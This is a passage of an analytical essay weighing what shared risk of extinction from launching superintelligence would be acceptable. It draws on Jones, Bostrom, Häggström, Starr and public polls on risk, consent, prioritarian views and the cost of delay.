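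### Whether people fear catastrophes more

It is not clear that people feel this aversion. Christoph Rheinberger's *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* cites, asked ordinary people and hazard experts to judge risks involving between one and 100 deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to the large accidents. But losing 100 people is very different from losing everyone, because their society survives.

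Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people instead of 99. As Parfit had predicted, most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with the 80 percent catastrophe. More of them did when the researchers asked about an animal species instead of humans, when they asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and especially when they said that the survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future.

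So people first react much like Jones's planner, and they move toward Parfit when reminded of what comes later. They may have forgotten about the future, or the researchers' prompts may have led them to the answer. Neither experiment offered a prize, so the results can't show what shared risk people would accept for longer lives.

### What the price of a small risk implies

The case for reducing a shared risk can rest on the value people place on their own lives, without counting future generations. In his 2025 paper, Jones starts from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death and concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe. He compares AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. He grants that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount, but many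 experts think the danger from AI is at least as large as that from Covid-19.

In his middle case, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

That figure is inconsistent with his own dollar values. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at his GDP per person of $85,000. The reduction in extinction risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. His model seems to weigh one year's spending against the benefits of ten years' spending. When all ten years are counted, the best level of spending in the middle case is zero, and it stays at zero until the extinction risk passes about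 2.4 percent.

His conclusion still holds if we accept the AI researchers' estimates. The corrected calculation puts the best level of spending at about 8 percent of GDP a year for their median risk of 5 percent, and about 21 percent for their mean of 16.2 percent. Even at a 1 percent risk, spending 2.7 percent of GDP would be justified if we also counted one future generation as large as ours and valued each of its lives at twice a middle-aged person's remaining years.

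With γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up even more, 87.5 percent of all consumption every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Because they assume 30 percent growth, this would delay reaching any given standard of living by only about seven years.

Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Even if annual spending has since grown a hundredfold, it is less than 0.02 percent of American GDP.

 

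Jones blames the gap partly on companies' incentives. A company that takes a risk that everyone shares keeps much of the profit if things go well, but its owners and staff bear only a tiny part of the loss if everyone dies. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research.

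## Consent, and people with different stakes

Someone who swallows the pill has agreed to its risk, but if a company launches a superintelligence, almost everyone at risk will have had no say. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the difference with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

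Häggström assumes that you would politely decline. The break-even formula gives the same answer, since for someone with 40 years left, five minutes justify at most about a one-in-four-million risk of death.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He concedes three differences. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger with the model, which might do a great deal of good but could also put eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks permission. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

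The point about larger stakes is doubtful. When everyone faces the same bet, the number of people cancels out, and each person can compare their own gain with their own risk. Five minutes is a tiny gain, while a cure for ageing would give each person decades. The taxi is therefore a fair comparison for one more chatbot but a poor one for a superintelligence that could deliver the cure.

Permission matters whatever the size of the prize. Stuart Russell complains in an interview, summarized in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, that AI companies are playing Russian roulette "with every human being on Earth, without our permission".

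Häggström gives the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem, and their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Nobody asked the public before the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then.

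### Chosen risks and imposed risks

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He compared the deaths per hour of activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity with their benefits in dollars. He measured the benefit of activities people choose by what they spend on them. For risks people cannot easily avoid, such as those from power stations, he estimated how much the activity adds to their income.

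Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones for the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people tolerate about eight times the risk when the benefit doubles. Taken literally, the factor of 1,000 means that someone who would accept a 5 percent risk from a pill they chose themselves would tolerate only 0.005 percent, or 50 micromorts, if somebody else chose it for them.

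The figure has not held up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's relationships and found that they depended heavily on how one handled the data. Starr's method also assumes that people accept whatever risks they currently live with. But someone who lives beside a dangerous factory may not know about the danger, or may not be able to afford to move.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The participants tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and from those they felt able to control. Later work by the same group suggested that much of the apparent effect of choice comes from other features of imposed risks, such as dread, unfairness and the chance of killing many people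 at once.

For most technologies it would matter which of these features people dislike. It matters less for superintelligence, which has all of them.

Regulators have mostly settled on smaller factors than Starr's. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), some regulators start from the risks people accept in everyday activities like driving, others start from the risks in industries with comparable benefits, and few seem to have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

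There is good evidence that people want imposed risks to be smaller than chosen ones, but very little agreement about how much smaller. If they had to be ten times smaller, an acceptable risk of 5 percent would fall to 0.5 percent when imposed, which is still 50 times the British yearly limit for the public.

### Why one risk level can't suit everyone

People who agreed on the odds and the prize would still disagree about whether to take the bet. The table gives the break-even risk for a prize of 20 extra years, treating each person's remaining years as certain. In the last column, survivors have a 10 percent chance of getting the prize.

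| Years left without the bet | 20 extra years, all equal | 20 extra years, 3% discount rate | 10% chance of 20 extra years, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (a young child) | 21% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 25% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 33% | 16% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| 9 | 69% | 59% | 18% |
| 2 (a terminal illness) | 91% | 88% | 50% |

If the prize is certain and all years count equally, even the child should accept a 5 percent risk, so these people have no real reason to disagree about a risk of a few percent. But if the prize is doubtful, as in the last column, a 5 percent risk is a bad bet for everyone with 40 or more years left and a good one for everyone with 20 or fewer.

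The risk of death a person should accept also depends on their wealth. Suppose AI lets everyone spend $80,000 a year for life but doesn't lengthen anyone's life. By Jones's function at γ = 2, someone who now spends $20,000 a year should accept a risk of up to 23 percent, someone who spends $40,000 should accept up to 8 percent, and someone who already spends $80,000 should accept none.

Love for other people brings the limits closer together. Suppose a woman has 9 years left and her grandchild has 75. If each counts only their own years, the highest risk worth taking for a certain 20 extra years is 69 percent for her and 21 percent for the child. If she counts the child's years as much as her own, they have 84 years between them without the bet and 124 if they take it and survive, so her limit falls to 32 percent. A grandchild who cared about her equally would have the same limit. Bostrom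 thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across the population, because young people also love their parents and grandparents. They don't quite cancel in this example, since her limit falls by 37 points and the child's rises by only 11.

People also differ in how they feel about risk. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports a survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.2 in their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", though the link may have other causes, such as age. In the break-even formula, attitude to risk alone can lower the limit for a 1,400-year life from 93 percent to 5 percent.

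### Rules for deciding together

With pills, people can make different choices, but a shared risk requires one decision for everybody, so someone has to choose a rule for making it.

In medicine, informed consent means each patient may refuse. Häggström doubts this can work for a whole society. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affects many people, and much of the technological progress that created today's wealth would never have happened. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything weaker than an individual veto should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

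Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks neither condition is met at present. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" and objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all in his paper.

A village of five people shows how much the rule matters. They have 60, 55, 50, 20 and 9 years left, and a single draw will either kill them all or give each of them 20 more years. All years count equally.

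| Rule | Highest shared risk the village accepts |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 25% |
| Four votes out of five | 27% |
| Simple majority | 29% |
| Highest average years of life | 34% |
| Priority to those with less time (half the years left, double the weight) | 46% |
| Only the person with the least time left counts | 69% |

*Unanimity* lets the person with the most to lose set the risk limit. Here that is the person with 60 years left, but in a real population it would be someone who refuses any risk, so the limit would be zero. Even a risk-free offer of endless life would fail, since 42 percent of the people in Barnett and Helphrey's survey would turn it down.

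*Majority rule* is less sensitive to refusals. If the villager with 9 years left is content and votes against every bet, the highest risk a simple majority accepts falls only from 29 to 27 percent. But majority rule ignores how much each person stands to win or lose. Without that refusal, a bet with a 28 percent risk passes by three votes to two, and the villager with 60 years left loses 2.4 years on average. At 33 percent the bet fails, although it would add to the village's total years.

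*The average* includes gains and losses but not consent. The contented villager's 20 extra years count as a gain even though the villager doesn't want them. Most of the models so far, including Jones's planner and Bostrom's basic model, work this way. Häggström argues that planners should use people's actual preferences, which include caring about future generations. That would give some weight to the loss of future generations even if the planner counts only people alive now.

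More than two billion of the people at risk are under 18 and can't vote. They also have the most years to lose, so a worldwide referendum would probably accept more risk than the whole population's interests justify.

### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

Many economists and philosophers hold the *prioritarian* view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors launching superintelligence sooner than his other models suggest, because the badly off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick don't have time to wait for a safer launch.

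He separates this from the point that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. A $100 bill usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But even if a rich person stranded without cash needed it just as much for a taxi home, a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person. Likewise, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a dying person's added year even if it is no more enjoyable than anyone else's.

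Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, so their youth doesn't mean they can more easily wait. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Adjusting for people's present ages narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it.

Bostrom's argument depends on who counts as badly off. Giving priority to people with little time left favors speed, while giving it to people who have lived few years favors the young, who gain from waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim merely for having lived less. He prefers to compare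 total lifespans, which in rich countries still favors speed, because people of about 80 can expect the shortest total lives. For poor countries he thinks the answer is unclear. On the "full cup" view, which he rejects, the old have already had a full life and the launch should come much later.

All these measures describe people's situations before the launch, but we could also look at how their lives turn out. If the village's bet goes wrong, the worst-off person is the one who dies youngest, at perhaps 20 instead of 80. Someone who cares above all about the worst life anyone might end up with would refuse every risk, however small. So giving priority to the worst off can support either the riskiest rule in the village table or a ban, depending on whether we judge who is worst off before or after the launch.

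Giving priority to the poor also favors speed only if the cures reach them. If the benefits go to rich countries first, the poor should want to wait. A farmer with 35 years left and a 10 percent chance of getting 20 extra years breaks even in life expectancy at a risk of death of about 5 percent. A banker with 45 years left who is sure to get the 20 years breaks even at 31 percent.

### Killing most people so that a few live longer

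Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader of the paper applied this to a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, more than the 40 they have now, so the deal is an improvement under Bostrom's simplest model.

The reader expects nearly everyone to find this deal horrible. But the deal is better than a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who rejects the deal and gives even slight weight to future generations should therefore reject the gamble too. To address the worry that the deal would split up families, the reader suggests that whole clusters of relatives and friends live or die together.

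Bostrom replied that his simplest model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models add factors it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same. Finally, some people care about equal outcomes, and the deal would produce very unequal ones.

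The first reply addresses only the 97 percent figure, but the argument also works at lower risks. The reader points out that if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. By the model's standard, launching then is no better or worse than killing about 2.6 billion people to benefit the rest. The appeal to equal outcomes is again open to the levelling-down objection.

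The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more serious. Running a risk of killing people is different from setting out to kill them, and we all impose small risks on strangers when we drive. But driving is excusable because those risks are tiny and most people accept the same risks from each other. A company that launched a system it believed had a one in three chance of killing everyone could hardly use that excuse.

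### What the public would accept

None of the surveys described here directly asked what risk of human extinction people would accept in return for longer lives or cures for disease. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 933 Australians in 2025, came closest. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

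Noetel's article paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so the answers are not break-even risks. Still, they are far below the risks the formula would justify. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 percent risk of death shortens life by about five months on average, and the prize is 20 years. A person would need a γ above 0.97 or a discount rate above 11 percent to justify refusing on these grounds alone. It seems more likely that many respondents didn't believe the promise, or objected to anyone taking the risk on their behalf.

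The question's framing also mattered. In the same survey, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1 percent risk is 300,000 times as large, yet as many as half the respondents may have been willing to consider it once the question included a prize.

Eighty percent of respondents would also support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. If the catastrophe kills everyone and success brings 1,400-year lives, the delay raises life expectancy for people younger than about 49, by the death rates used earlier for rich countries. A majority also supported delays of 50 years. By the same arithmetic, a delay that long would lower life expectancy even for a 20-year-old, so these people were either thinking of others or not expecting anything like 1,400 years.

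Other polls ask about benefits and risks without giving any numbers. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians whether, on balance, AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks or the reverse. In 2026, 64 percent said the risks were greater and 34 percent the benefits, compared with 52 and 45 percent in 2024.

Americans look more favorable in a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in which 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter how large the potential benefits. However, the question covers AI in general, which for most people probably means chatbots.

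*My hobby*, by nablatheta, describes small polls of Americans that a blogger paid a commercial pollster to run. Only 6 percent called building superintelligent AI a good idea, and 75 percent called it a bad one. Asked whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", with the option of changing their minds later, 66 percent said yes. If both figures are right, at least 41 percent of Americans want to live forever in perfect health but oppose building the AI that might make it possible.

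These polls are rough. According to the discussion under *My hobby*, each question had 200 to 500 respondents, and the blogger does not name the pollster. One commenter suggested that people answer differently when a question is about their own life than when it is about changing the world for everyone. If so, the gap between 66 and 6 percent may partly reflect the difference between choosing a bet for yourself and having others choose it for you.

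Someone can expect a disaster and still accept the risk of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues. Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may accept the risk, feel unable to change it, or not quite believe their own answer. The poll suggests that elections are still a long way from giving the kind of consent Häggström wants.

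AIPI (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 about how to regulate AI, says pollsters have rarely measured public preferences against the tradeoffs involved. A better poll would ask about these tradeoffs directly, stating the chance that everyone dies, the prize, the chance of getting it and what happens if people wait.

### The people who die while others wait

Nobody has consented to ageing either. About 62 million people die each year, and if a superintelligence could have saved them, a government that banned it would have made a fatal decision on their behalf. Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, can be read as a point about consent, since launching and waiting each impose deaths on people who wanted the other.

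How much people lose by waiting depends on the prize. The Australian question describes a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5 to 0.5 percent. If the disaster would kill everyone, the delay prevents about 370 million deaths on average (4.5 percent of 8.2 billion). About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during those ten years. So the delay loses more lives than it saves only if a successful launch would prevent more than about 60 percent of those ordinary deaths. A cure for ageing that reached everyone would do that, but the forecasters who expect Americans to live to 95 by 2100 are predicting a much smaller gain.

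Most people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, especially when the rescue is uncertain. A ban on superintelligence would take away a chance of a cure, not an existing drug, and people could still look for cures in ways that don't endanger everybody else. The more promising those other ways are, the weaker dying people's complaint against a ban. Someone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that those other ways will produce few cures in time has a stronger case for regarding a long ban as a harm.

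Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is of limited help on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation has a 97 percent chance of success and the patient will die without it. Surgeons sometimes operate on unconscious patients because they can assume the patients would agree. No one can assume the public would agree to superintelligence when three-quarters of the people polled call it a bad idea.

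A shared launch is also like operating on a whole ward at once, where some patients have failing hearts and others have sprained ankles. The heart patients can fairly say that waiting will kill them, which gives the others a reason to listen, to pay for faster research and perhaps to accept a small risk for their sake. The surgeon still has to ask the patients before starting, and an AI company has even less excuse for not asking, because it also profits from the launch.
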